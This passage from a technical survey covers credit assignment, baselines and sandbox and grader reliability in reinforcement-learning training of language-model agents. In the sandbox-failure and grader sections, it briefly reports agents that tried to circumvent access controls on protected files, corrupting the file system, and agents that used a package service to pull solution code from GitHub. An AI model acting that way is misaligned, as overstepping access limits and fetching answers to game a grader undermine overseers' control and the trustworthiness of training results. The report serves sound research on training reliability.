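Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, developed this idea for systems in which some of the randomness comes from outside and the agent can't influence it. One example is a load balancer, a program that assigns computing jobs to two servers. Jobs arrive at random times, and a few are very large. The program observes the length of each queue, and its reward is higher when jobs finish sooner. If a burst of large jobs arrives just after a good choice, the queues build up and the reward is low, whereas a quiet spell can make the reward high even after a bad choice.

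An ordinary baseline depends only on the queues at the time of the choice, so it can't correct for jobs that arrive later. Mao and colleagues' input-dependent baseline takes those jobs into account too. For an agent with one terminal reward, it is

$$b(h_t,\omega)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid h_t,\omega],$$

the expected reward given the history $h_t$ and the environment schedule $\omega$. The agent never sees the future part of the schedule. Only the trainer uses it, after the rollout is over, so the finished agent can work without it.

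The proof for an ordinary baseline still works when the baseline uses information from after the action. Once we fix the history and the schedule, the baseline is a constant, so its contribution to the gradient averages to zero. This holds for every schedule, so it also holds on average. The proof uses $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ as the probability of the action even though the schedule is fixed, which is correct only if the draws and the action are independent given the history. The load balancer meets this condition because the same jobs arrive whichever server it picks. A tool-using agent meets it if the environment fixes the result of every possible call in advance, as it does with event keys.

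In the refund task, if the agent retries after half of the failures, the baseline is 1 for schedules in which the tool works and 0.5 for schedules in which it fails. The advantage is therefore 0 when the tool works, +0.5 when it fails and the agent retries, and −0.5 when it fails and the agent gives up. These are the skill terms from the earlier decomposition. The ordinary baseline of 0.85 gives advantages of +0.15, +0.15 and −0.85 in the same three cases.

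In the load-balancing test, the input-dependent baseline made gradient variance 50 times lower than an ordinary baseline did, and the program trained with it earned 33% more reward. Only this program came close to the best policy, which is to send each job to the shorter queue. Mao and colleagues also trained simulated robots under random disturbances, such as a walker in changing wind. The new baseline raised the robots' reward by between 25% and a factor of three on disturbances absent from training.

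We shouldn't expect a 50-fold reduction for most agents. At the start of a rollout, the variance of the advantage falls by a fraction equal to the luck share, as it does with pairing, so a 50-fold reduction would require a luck share of 0.98. The shares in Sakib's simulated office were about half that or less.

### A paired group as a sampled baseline

The input-dependent baseline is hard to learn because it is a function of a long sequence of random events. Mao and colleagues first tried a recurrent network that reads the whole sequence, but it gave no significant improvement over an ordinary baseline. Repeating each sequence worked better. Their training program runs several rollouts on the same sequence, adjusts a value network to half of them, and uses the adjusted network as the baseline for the other half, then swaps the halves. Keeping the halves separate prevents a rollout's own actions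 from influencing its baseline.

A group of paired rollouts provides a similar baseline without a network. The average reward of the other rollouts in the group estimates $\mathbb{E}[R\mid h_0,\omega]$, the input-dependent baseline at the start of the task. But this average doesn't account for what the agent has done by turn $t$, and it is noisy. In the refund task after a tool failure, an average over seven other rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.19.

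An exact input-dependent baseline, unlike pairing, would let each rollout keep its own schedule. This matters in Sakib's counterexample, where the grader fails 10% of correct rollouts and pairing more than doubled the gradient variance. If the trainer knows the exact baselines and runs eight rollouts with separate schedules, the ordinary baseline of 0.45 gives a gradient variance of 0.0014. A baseline that accounts for the grader's errors gives 0.0007, because it assigns zero advantage to any rollout the grader would have failed whatever it did.

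### Two tools and a baseline that teaches nothing

The independence condition is easy to violate. Suppose an agent picks between two tools with equal probability and gets one attempt. The better tool fails 10% of the time and the worse one 50%, so the expected reward is 0.7. As with the two servers in the earlier example, picking the better tool raises the expected reward by 0.2 and picking the worse one lowers it by 0.2.

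A trainer who wants to avoid penalizing an agent for bad luck might use one baseline for rollouts in which the call failed and another for rollouts in which it worked. Rollouts with a failed call all earn 0 and the rest all earn 1, so each baseline equals the reward of every rollout in its group. All the advantages are then zero, and the agent never learns to prefer the better tool.

Suppose the trainer instead uses a baseline for each combination of tools that were down, including the tool the agent didn't call.

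| Tools that were down | Probability | Baseline | Advantage of better tool | Advantage of worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the worse one | 0.45 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the better one | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The better tool's average advantage is 0.45 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = +0.2, which is correct, and the worse tool's is −0.2. If the policy has one parameter, with a score of +0.5 for the better tool and −0.5 for the worse one, the variance of the gradient falls from 0.0425 with the ordinary baseline to 0.0213.

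The two baselines differ because a failed call is partly a result of the agent's choice, while whether each tool was down does not depend on that choice. Five out of six failed calls used the worse tool, so a baseline for failed calls already includes most of the blame for choosing it.

The same test applies to other information that a trainer might take from an agent's logs.

| Information | Can the baseline for the whole rollout use it? |
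|---|---|
| A separate monitor found a server down all day | Yes, if the agent's requests didn't cause the outage |
| The schedule would have failed a particular call | Yes, because the trainer fixed the schedule in advance |
| Four calls failed | No, because the number depends on which tools the agent called and how often |
| A command timed out | No, because the agent may have chosen a slow method |
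| The site showed a CAPTCHA after many requests | No, because the agent made the requests |

An event that the agent caused can still be included in the baseline for its later actions. If the agent's requests trigger a CAPTCHA at turn 5, the CAPTCHA is part of the history by turn 6, so that turn's baseline should include it, though the baselines for the first five turns should not. Group-relative training uses the same baseline for every turn of a rollout, so that baseline can include only information that none of the agent's actions affected.

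### Learning which information reflects luck

On a live website, the trainer has no list of the environment's random draws, only a transcript that mixes the effects of luck with those of the agent's actions. Counterfactual credit assignment, the method Mesnard and colleagues propose, tries to extract the part that reflects luck.

One network compresses what happened after an action into a summary. A second network predicts the reward from the history and the summary, and this prediction serves as the baseline. A third uses the same inputs to predict which action the agent took. Training pushes the first network towards summaries that help predict the reward and penalises it for summaries that help predict the action. In the two-tool example, the summary "the call failed" would be penalised because it raises the chance of predicting the tool correctly from one in two to five in six.

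The baseline adds no bias if the summary is independent of the action, given the history. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the variance of the advantage is then no higher than with an ordinary baseline. In practice the independence is only approximate, and their first experiment shows what happens when it fails. The agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and must choose the same number. Its reward falls with the square of its error and includes random noise. It then receives feedback that mixes information about the number, its choice and the noise.

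As the noise increased, ordinary policy-gradient training got much worse, while the new method hardly changed. But it did less well when there was very little noise, because its summaries still contained traces of the action and the baseline therefore counted part of the agent's skill as chance. Performance dropped sharply when Mesnard and colleagues weakened the penalty. In the extreme case, the baseline counts the whole result as chance and the agent learns nothing, which they compare to learned helplessness.

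Another experiment adds luck between an action and its reward. The agent can pick up a key in one room, collects ten apples in a second, and earns 1 point in a third for opening a door with the key. The apples are worth either 1 point each or 10 points each in a given episode, so the total can vary by 90 points for reasons unrelated to the key. An ordinary method with a critic needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while counterfactual credit assignment learned to open it much sooner. When every apple was worth 1 point, both methods solved the task.

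### Correcting for what hindsight reveals

A trainer can also let the summary contain information about the action and correct for it. Mesnard and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased if the trainer multiplies the baseline by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{P(a\mid h,\Phi)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the summary. The numerator is the probability of the action beforehand, and the denominator is its probability in hindsight.

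In the two-tool example, suppose the summary is whether the call worked. A successful call used the better tool with probability 0.45/0.7 = 0.643. The ratio for the better tool is 0.5/0.643 = 0.78, so a success with it gets an advantage of 1 − 0.78 = +0.22. For the worse tool, the ratio is 1.4, so a success gets −0.4. Failures get 0 because both the reward and the baseline are 0. The better tool works 90% of the time and the worse tool 50%, so with the correction their average advantages have the right values, 0.9 × 0.22 = +0.2 and 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2.

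When the summary is the reward itself, as it is here, this gives a version of hindsight credit assignment, a method introduced in 2019. Its weakness is that the trainer needs accurate hindsight probabilities, which depend on what it is trying to learn. For example, the probability that a successful call used the better tool depends on how often each tool works. If the trainer wrongly treated both tools as equally likely in hindsight, the ratio would be 1 and every advantage would again be zero.

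Errors in these probabilities may explain why the two versions of hindsight credit assignment that Mesnard and colleagues tested performed poorly in the key experiment, even when every apple was worth 1 point. The ordinary method solved that task.

### Estimating how lucky a result was

Several of the same researchers later tried to measure luck from the reward alone. Mesnard, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Quantile Credit Assignment*, define the luck of a result as its quantile, which is its rank among all the results that the same action could have produced. A result with a quantile of 0.9 is better than 90% of what the action would earn. The baseline is the average result of the policy's possible actions at that same level of luck:

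$$b(h,\hat\tau)=\sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'\mid h)\,F^{-1}_{a'}(\hat\tau),$$

where $\hat\tau$ is the quantile of the observed result and $F^{-1}_{a'}(\hat\tau)$ is the result that action $a'$ would give at that quantile.

Both tools fail at luck levels below 0.1, and both work above 0.5. Between 0.1 and 0.5, only the better tool works. The baseline there is 0.5, so the better tool gets +0.5 and the worse one −0.5. This range covers 40% of the levels, which gives the correct averages of +0.2 and −0.2.

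When rewards are 0 or 1, as is common for language-model agents, a success with the better tool could have any luck level from 0.1 to 1, so the trainer has to draw a level at random from that range. If it always used the midpoint, for example, these successes would have a baseline of 1 and earn no credit.

A result must be ranked only against other results of the same action. Mesnard and colleagues also consider ranking it against all results from the same state, whichever action produced them, but advise against this because the agent's choice would then count as luck. They nevertheless state in an appendix that this variant is unbiased. That can't be right if the luck level comes from the observed result. The baseline at that rank would be the result itself, so every advantage would be zero, as with the baseline for failed calls.

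Even the recommended version is unbiased only if the quantiles are exact. Errors in the quantiles can make the estimated luck depend on the action, which would bias the update. An ordinary baseline doesn't depend on the action, so it adds no bias even when it is badly wrong.

The table shows how each approach divides credit in the two-tool example. If a method can give several values for the same event, the table shows their average.

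| What happens | Probability | Ordinary baseline | Which tools were down | Corrected hindsight | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool works | 0.45 | +0.30 | +0.25 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Better tool fails | 0.05 | −0.70 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse tool works | 0.25 | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Worse tool fails | 0.25 | −0.70 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.40 |

In every column, credit averages +0.2 for the better tool and −0.2 for the worse one, so all four methods give the same expected update. But they assign different credit to individual calls. A lucky success with the worse tool gets +0.30 from one method and −0.40 from another. The policy gradient determines only an action's average credit, so these methods can't establish how much credit a particular call deserves.

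Quantiles can leave out information that is plain from the transcript. Suppose someone driving home can choose between routes. Bad weather slows every route, so looking at the weather is a more direct way to judge the trip's luck than ranking its duration. A second version of the method therefore predicts the luck level from everything that happened after the action.

In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two coloured squares. The correct one added 1 point to a random bonus of up to 5 points, and a later colour revealed the size of the bonus. The quantile version that used later events came close to the maximum of nine correct choices, as did counterfactual credit assignment, while the version that used only the reward did slightly better than the 4.5 expected from guessing. In a variant of the key task with random rewards at every step in the second room, both quantile versions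 learned to open the door, but counterfactual credit assignment did not.

### Counterfactual Shapley credit

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, rerun rollouts with some of the actions changed. Their method works as follows:

1. The trainer takes a finished rollout and selects some of its actions.
2. It returns to the start in a simulator and replaces the selected actions with new draws from the policy.
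3. Wherever the state and action match the original rollout, the simulator reuses the original random draw. Elsewhere it draws again.
4. The original reward minus the new reward measures the joint contribution of the selected actions.

An action's Shapley value is the amount it adds to this contribution, averaged over every order in which the trainer could replace the actions one by one. The values for a rollout add up to its reward minus the reward when every action is replaced. Li and colleagues prove that using these values leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. With the two tools, the expected values match those in the column for which tools were down.

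A rollout with 100 actions has about 10³⁰ possible selections, so the trainer has to sample. In their main test, SkillLuck, Li and colleagues sampled one selection at random per rollout.

In SkillLuck, the agent's first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the reward depends only on the last action, where one option earns 1 and the other earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0, and its later actions have no effect. The best agent chooses the skill branch and always earns 1, compared with an average of 0.5 on the luck branch.

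Suppose an agent that acts at random takes the skill branch and happens to choose the right last action. Ignoring discounting, the first action's Shapley value is 0.125 and the last action's is 0.375. On the luck branch, the last action gets 0. The first action gets +0.25 if the agent wins the coin flip and −0.25 if it loses, so its average is 0.

Li and colleagues argue that the first action should get more credit in the skilful rollout than on the luck branch, and that only their method achieves this. By this calculation, their method does so only when credit is averaged over the coin flip. In a single lucky win, it gives the first action twice as much credit as in the skilful rollout.

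The other methods fall short for several reasons:

- The ordinary advantage gives the first action 0 on both branches, because an agent that acts at random earns 0.5 on average either way. This is correct for the policy gradient at that stage. The skill branch becomes the better choice only as the agent learns the last action.
- Hindsight credit assignment based on the final state can't tell the branches apart, because both end with the same observation.
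- Methods that train a network to predict the total reward, and credit each step with the change in the prediction, mix the effect of the coin flip with the effect of the action.
- Counterfactual and quantile credit assignment judge each action separately. According to Li and colleagues, they therefore overlook what an early action achieves in combination with later ones.

In the experiment, each rollout had 100 steps and each method had 50 training runs of up to 3,000 rollouts. A run succeeded if, for 200 rollouts in a row, the agent chose the best action with probability above 0.9 wherever its choice mattered. With no added noise, hindsight credit assignment failed, but several older methods did as well as the Shapley method or slightly better, because the Shapley method's estimate from one random selection per rollout is rough.

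Li and colleagues then added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the reward at every step. Over the whole rollout, the noise adds up to a standard deviation of about 29, while the branches differ by only about 0.5 in expected reward. PPO and the basic policy-gradient method both failed. The Shapley method now did better than all the others because it reuses the original noise wherever the rerun matches the original, so much of the noise cancels in the difference between the two.

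The extra rerun doubled the simulation needed per rollout, but the method needed at most a quarter as many rollouts. In a separate, noisier test where only the first of 100 actions mattered, the method succeeded in every run, while the basic policy-gradient method succeeded in about 58% of runs and PPO in 5%.

These are small artificial tasks. The method is limited for agents with real tools because it needs a simulator that the trainer can reset and assumes that the random draws at different steps are independent. A server outage that lasts for the rest of a rollout breaks that assumption. If the rerun makes a different call and the simulator draws again, the server may come back up, and the changed action would get credit for ending the outage.

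### What researchers have tried on language-model agents

The papers on input-dependent baselines, counterfactual and quantile credit assignment, and counterfactual Shapley credit tested these methods on queues, simulated robots, grid worlds and similar tasks, and none trained a language-model agent. Sakib's paired groups come closest, because the group average reflects tool failures and grading errors that occur after the agent acts.

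*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduced HCAPO, which it describes as the first hindsight credit assignment method for language-model agents. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), HCAPO runs the language model over the actions a second time with the outcome included, and uses the resulting probabilities as its hindsight probabilities. *RELACE* (2026) also bases credit on how likely an action looks in retrospect.

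These methods use the outcome of the rollout, which mixes luck with the agent's own choices, so their results depend on how accurate the hindsight probabilities are. A language model may recognise that opening the right file made success more likely, but it can't tell from one successful call that the tool fails half the time. In the ALFWorld audit's small training test, adding hindsight information gave no consistent benefit.

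Other work accounts for the state of a page or tool by using the step-level credit mentioned earlier, which compares actions that followed the same observation. In *TAPO*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, GiGPO, with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model solved 75.2% of WebShop tasks and 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks with GiGPO, compared with 66.1% and 77.6% with GRPO.

This kind of comparison removes the effect of luck that came before the action. If the refund tool has just failed in three rollouts, GiGPO compares the next actions in those rollouts with each other, not with actions from rollouts in which the tool worked. It doesn't correct for failures after the action. The gains above are also weak evidence of how well GiGPO handles luck, because both benchmarks have little randomness once a task has started. The gains are more likely to come from separating the effects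 of the agent's own choices.

Finding matching steps is difficult. *BiPACE* (2026) points out that exact matching leaves many observations without a match and separates observations that mean the same thing but are worded slightly differently. Matching by appearance can also group situations that look alike but behave differently. In *SHADOW*, Liu, Lu and Yang (2026) therefore also group steps by how the environment moves from one state to the next. They report success-rate gains on ALFWorld of 9.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.6% with a 7-billion-parameter model. Any method of this kind must not group steps by the environment's response to the action being judged, or it would compare failed calls only with other failed calls, as in the two-tool example.

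*Role-Agent* (2026) tries to reduce credit for lucky successes. The agent predicts what the environment will do next, and the trainer reduces the credit for an action if the prediction is wrong. But a wrong prediction shows only that the result was hard to foresee. A web search can be the best available action because the agent doesn't know what it will find, and this rule would give it less credit than an equally useful action with a more predictable result.

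## Which randomness to remove and which to train on

Pairing and better baselines limit how much luck affects the credit an agent's actions receive, without changing the environment. A trainer can also repair the environment, discard rollouts spoiled by its faults, or add faults on purpose. All three can change what the agent learns to do, so the trainer first has to decide which faults belong in the task.

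Refund tools will sometimes fail when people use a refund agent, so coping with failure is part of the agent's job. If the tool never fails in training, the agent never learns when to retry. It would then probably do no better than the 85% it started with when released to users whose tool fails 30% of the time. A full disk on the developer's training cluster is a problem users will never encounter. If it is left in training, the agent may pick up habits that suit only the cluster, like the coding agent in the earlier example that stopped running tests because each run might hang.

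### Repairing what users will never meet

The argument for a clean, repeatable environment is that even rare faults can do a lot of damage. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a sandbox error that left the agent's observations empty for about 40 steps, which made the reward for the whole rollout meaningless. In another bug, settings from the remote sandbox overrode the system's own and produced wrong verdicts on 6–7% of samples. After the developers fixed these and other faults, the rate of false sandbox feedback fell from about 16% to under 2%, and training collapsed roughly a tenth as often. They were also improving other parts of the system, so the fixes may not account for all of these gains.

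The same developers also add faults on purpose, including missing packages, commands that fail temporarily, truncated output and noisy logs. This is consistent with their repairs, which removed faults that hid the environment from the agent or reversed its grade. A user's machine may well lack a package, and the task is still solvable and the tests still accurate without it.

### Discarding spoiled rollouts

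Repairs don't catch everything, so some training systems also discard rollouts that the infrastructure spoiled. *SWE-Master* decides what to do from the reason a rollout stopped:

| Why the rollout stopped | Reward | Does it affect training? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted its work | 1 or 0 | Yes |
| Time, turns or tokens ran out | 0.5 or 0 | Yes |
| The container failed | None | No |
| A server returned an error | None | No |

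Early in training, about 24% of the rollouts that ran out of time, turns or tokens contained a correct repair that the agent had not submitted. When a rollout reaches one of these limits, the system therefore submits the code as it stands and gives half the usual reward if it passes.

A discarded rollout also has to stay out of the group average. If it counted as a 0, it would lower the baseline and give the other rollouts credit they hadn't earned. *ClawGym II* excludes rollouts with explicit sandbox failures from both the advantage calculation and the update.

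Discarding rollouts that lose their sandbox would only reduce the amount of data if the agent's behaviour didn't affect the chance of a loss, but longer rollouts are more likely to be lost. Suppose each turn has a 0.1% chance of losing the sandbox, and an approach succeeds after 20 turns half the time and fails after 200 turns the other half. About 98% of the successes survive but only 82% of the failures, so the approach appears to succeed 54% of the time. Another approach that also succeeds half the time, but fails after 20 turns, still appears to succeed 50% of the time. Training would slightly favour the approach that fails slowly. It is realistic to assume that failures take longer, since success rates fell as rollouts got longer in all four datasets used in *SWE-Master*.

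Saving the rollout avoids this problem. In *GLM-5* (2026), the servers that run the model regularly signal that they are working. If one fails, the system removes it and sends retries to a healthy server, so the rollout continues. Huang and colleagues had a related problem at DeepSeek, where other work often interrupts training jobs. The program controlling the agent used to stop with the job, while the sandbox remained. The system resumed by replaying a log of commands with their recorded results, because rerunning some commands would have changed the sandbox again. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, that program has run outside the training job, which reconnects to it after an interruption.

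### When the agent breaks its own sandbox

Discarding a run is harder to defend when the agent may have caused the failure. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that searched every file from the root directory, read a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line forever, and filled tens of gigabytes of storage. A third tried to get around access controls on protected files and corrupted the file system.

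*SWE-Master* justifies its rule by citing containers that fail to start, which can't be the agent's fault. But it also counts environment crashes as container failures, and an agent can cause those.

Suppose an agent can process a large file in two ways. Loading it all at once exhausts the memory and kills the container in 40% of attempts, and gives the right answer in 90% of the rest. Reading the file in pieces never exhausts the memory, and gives the right answer 80% of the time.

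| | Container survives | Success if it survives | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads everything | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Reads in pieces | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Reading in pieces is much better, but a trainer who discards the crashes compares 90% with 80% and teaches the agent to load everything.

This follows from what the discarding rule maximises. Let $K$ be 1 if the trainer keeps a rollout and 0 otherwise. The success rate among kept rollouts is $\mathbb{E}[RK]/\mathbb{E}[K]$, and its gradient is

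$$\nabla_\theta\frac{\mathbb{E}[RK]}{\mathbb{E}[K]}=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b_K)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;\Big|\;K=1\Big],$$

where $b_K$ is the average reward among kept rollouts. Apart from corrections for small groups, the right-hand side is the usual policy-gradient update on the rollouts that remain. The agent therefore learns to succeed in cases where the sandbox survives, and gets no credit for keeping it alive.

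Penalising crashes can be just as misleading as discarding them. The container may have less memory than users' computers, or other jobs on a crowded machine may have caused the crash. In the earlier example where each test run might hang the sandbox, counting hangs as failures made testing look worse than submitting at once, 74% against 80%. Discarding them gives 90% against 80%, which is the right comparison if users' sandboxes don't hang.

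The cause of a failure is also often unknown. *Sandman* sorted the losses in its test and production runs by cause, and about half of the total had no established cause. A trainer can still settle many cases with a few checks:

1. If the sandbox failed before the agent's first action, discard the rollout.
2. If a machine or shared service failed for several rollouts at once, look for a command that could have caused it. Discard the rollouts that had no part in the failure.
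3. Otherwise, restore the state before the last few commands on a separate machine, with the memory and time limits that users will have, and run the same commands several times.
4. If the failure recurs, keep the rollout and score it 0. If it doesn't, continue from the saved state or discard the rollout.

The third check has to run under the same limits as users have, because the agent should be penalised only for crashes that users would also see. It also needs enough repeats, because a command that crashes 40% of the time has a 22% chance of getting through three reruns without crashing.

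When failures remain unexplained, the trainer can compute the update twice, once discarding those rollouts and once scoring them 0. If one update makes an action more likely and the other makes it less likely, as would happen with loading the whole file, those failures need a closer look. The trainer should also watch the share of rollouts discarded. In the example, it would rise from 20% to 40% as the agent went from choosing the two methods equally often to always loading the whole file.

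### When a repeatable grader is wrong every time

Graders need repairs too. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) describes how the company checked public collections of coding tasks before training on them. Each task's tests had to pass with the reference solution and fail on the unchanged code. The company retried failures up to ten times to tell flaky tasks from broken ones, and ran second passes to find inconsistent results. In one collection, 4,522 of 4,578 tasks passed these checks, and most of the rejected tasks had tests that depended on timing or the network. In another, only 2,232 of 4,703 tasks passed.

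These checks are worth running, but they miss some flaky tests, especially if they require only one pass in ten attempts. A reference solution that passes only half the time would then have a 99.9% chance of meeting that requirement.

Prime Intellect also points out that checking the reference solution can't reveal tests that reject other correct solutions. Such tests were among the main defects OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

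Attempts to make a grader repeatable can introduce the same error. If a grader downloads packages while it runs, its verdict can change when an outside server changes. Internet access also lets agents look for the answer, and Huang and colleagues caught agents using a package service to retrieve code from GitHub. One remedy is to disconnect the grader and give it a stored copy of every package the reference solution needs, but a correct repair that uses a different package or version may then fail.

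Ding and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in the programming language Go, selected because the reference solution changes the project's list of packages. With the network simply switched off, the reference solution failed on 8. With a package store built from the reference solution, it passed on all 11, so the usual check would have approved the grader.

Ding and colleagues then graded 15 repairs that the official grader had accepted, covering seven of these tasks. The grader with the package store rejected six of them in all three runs. Once they added the packages those six repairs needed, all six passed every time. On one task, repairs from three models failed because each used a package version that the reference solution didn't use.

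Ding and colleagues chose tasks where the problem was likely, so six out of 15 isn't an estimate of how common it is. In their later samples, five more tasks had reference solutions that changed packages, and the store caused no rejections on any of them. In the main sample, switching off the network without adding a store caused no rejections among 59 accepted Go repairs, but the true rate could still be almost 5%, even if the repairs are treated as independent.

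Regrading can't correct a fixed error like this, so training would steadily discourage the rejected repairs. An agent could learn to avoid adding packages even when a new package is the best solution. Checking several different accepted repairs, as Ding and colleagues did, can expose the error.

### Training with faults on purpose

The simplest argument for training with a fault that users will meet is that the agent gets to practise handling it. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, tested this with NoisyAgent, a method that adds faults to simulated customer-service and delivery tasks. Some tool calls return errors, or incomplete, misleading or padded results. Some simulated users are vague, change their minds or include irrelevant details. The underlying goal stays the same so that the task remains solvable.

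The agent attempts each task 64 times. Training starts without faults, and at most half of the attempts ever contain them. Whenever the success rate with faults comes within 5 percentage points of the rate without them, the system makes the faults harder and adds them to more attempts. It calculates advantages separately for attempts with and without faults, so the agent isn't penalized for being given harder conditions. Using separate baselines is legitimate because the trainer assigns the faults independently of the agent's actions.

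Chen and colleagues trained two models with NoisyAgent and compared them with models trained by GSPO, the relative of GRPO on which NoisyAgent is based. Averaged over six types of task, the success rates were:

| Model | Tested | GSPO, no faults in training | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | With faults | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| 8 billion parameters | Without faults | 28.6% | 29.9% |
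| 32 billion parameters | With faults | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| 32 billion parameters | Without faults | 35.9% | 37.7% |

NoisyAgent did better on every type of task for both models, but the gains were small when there were no faults, and the results are reported without uncertainty intervals. The benchmark also uses the same broad types of fault as the training, and several of the same researchers worked on both. The gains may be smaller with unplanned faults.

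The benefit of training with faults depends heavily on how they are introduced. On food-delivery tasks with faults, the smaller model succeeded 21.5% of the time after training with the full method and 16.0% after training without faults. When every training rollout contained faults, it succeeded only 13.25% of the time, barely above the untrained model's 11.75%, and its success rate without faults dropped to 14.75%. Keeping the faults at a fixed difficulty did much less harm, with success rates of 20.0% with faults and 21.5% without. The agent seems to need some rollouts without faults to learn the task itself.

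The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach in a large model from the Chinese company Meituan. With training that included faults, the model did substantially better in imperfect environments and about the same or slightly better on standard benchmarks. Some NoisyAgent researchers also work at Meituan, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

### Training with users who leave things out

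In October 2026, a study of simulated users reached a much less encouraging result. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, let a simulated customer reply as usual, then replaced some of the sentences with the marker "inaudible" before the agent saw them. The customer's knowledge and goals and the grading stayed the same. They trained agents with GRPO and tested each one with complete and incomplete replies. These are the success rates for a model with 4 billion parameters, where incomplete means that each sentence had a 40% chance of being hidden:

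| Trained with | τ²-bench, complete | τ²-bench, incomplete | ToolWOZ, complete | ToolWOZ, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Incomplete replies | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with incomplete replies didn't make agents better at handling them. Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or hiding more sentences as training went on, improved scores by at most about 3 points over training with complete replies alone. Three runs of a single set-up differed by up to 6.1 points, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance.

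Telling the agent to ask more questions didn't help either. It asked five times as often after a hidden sentence, but its success changed by less than 2 points. Bao and colleagues then went back to 150 moments where a needed detail seemed to have been lost. Restoring the customer's words raised success by 11 points. Asking the customer to repeat them at exactly those moments recovered 41% of this gain, but asking after every hidden sentence recovered only 12%. The agent evidently had trouble recognising which missing details mattered.

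Their solution assigns step-level credit without needing matching observations. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task requires, what is missing and what it has done about that, and training compares turns with matching notes. With incomplete replies on ToolWOZ, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 74.8% to 81.5% and a 2-billion-parameter model's from 72.0% to 76.8%.

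Bao and colleagues conclude that better credit assignment makes training with incomplete replies useful. But when they used the same method with complete replies only, the two models reached 80.8% and 72.9% in the same test. Almost all of the larger model's gain therefore came from the method. Practice with incomplete replies added just 0.7 points for that model and 3.9 points for the smaller one.

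These results don't refute NoisyAgent. A retry or a second source can often make up for a failed tool call, whereas a hidden sentence removes information that the grade depends on. NoisyAgent also adjusts the difficulty to the agent's progress, while Bao and colleagues raised it on a fixed timetable. But NoisyAgent's average gains with faults, 3.8 and 4.7 points, are smaller than the 6.1-point spread that Bao and colleagues saw between identical runs. The spread may differ for NoisyAgent, which used different models and tasks, but repeated training runs are needed to confirm its gains.

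Incomplete replies may also be unrealistic, since real users rarely announce that a sentence is missing. Simulated users differ from people in other ways too. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users on τ-bench, but in 82–84% when leading models played the user. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that small models trained only with cooperative users improved much less with users who were impatient, wandered off the subject, sent unfinished messages or asked for unavailable services.

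A simulator that makes no mistakes can therefore still be poor for training if it is more helpful than people are. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant trained with a role-playing model earned higher rewards from that model. But when people compared it with its untrained version, it won only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points).

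Phan and colleagues trained a user simulator on human conversations and on people's accounts of why they wrote what they did. The simulator learned habits such as leaving preferences unstated and changing requirements along the way. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine other simulators. This is good evidence that the skills carry over to new simulators, but weaker evidence that they carry over to people.

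### Seeds that an agent can memorise

Fixing the random draws makes an environment repeatable, but if a task has the same draws every time, the agent can learn the draws instead of the skill. For example, if the first refund on order 1001 always fails, the agent may learn to treat order 1001 differently without learning what to do when a refund fails.

A fixed schedule can even teach the wrong choice. In the earlier example with two tools, the better tool is down while the worse one works in 5% of schedules. If each task keeps one schedule throughout training, an agent that recognises its tasks will learn to use the worse tool on the tasks with those schedules.

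Ng and Jordan's guarantee for reused scenarios requires enough scenarios for the policy's complexity, and a language model is a very complex policy. Direct evidence on whether agents memorise schedules is lacking. The closest comes from the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, which found that models trained in a single harness came to rely on its conventions. When the tool-call format changed, they produced significantly more calls that the software couldn't read. The developers responded by training in several harnesses and varying the tool names, the formats and how the harness shortened the transcript.

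Pairing requires a shared schedule only within a group of rollouts, so the next group for the same task can use a new seed. But each update still includes fewer schedules than it would without pairing. For testing, the developer should hold out both some seeds and some types of fault from training.

### Success on average and success every time

Standard training with a reward of 0 or 1 optimizes the average success rate. Someone who relies on an agent daily may care more about whether it works every time. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, it succeeds $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$.

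For a single task, raising one raises the other. Across several tasks they can conflict. Here are two agents with two equally common tasks:

| | First task | Second task | Average success | All four attempts succeed | At least one of four succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 40% | 70% | 51% | 94% |
| Agent B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 99.6% |

B is better on average, but A is more dependable, because its users can count on one of the tasks. To train for consistency, a trainer could maximise $p^k$, whose gradient is

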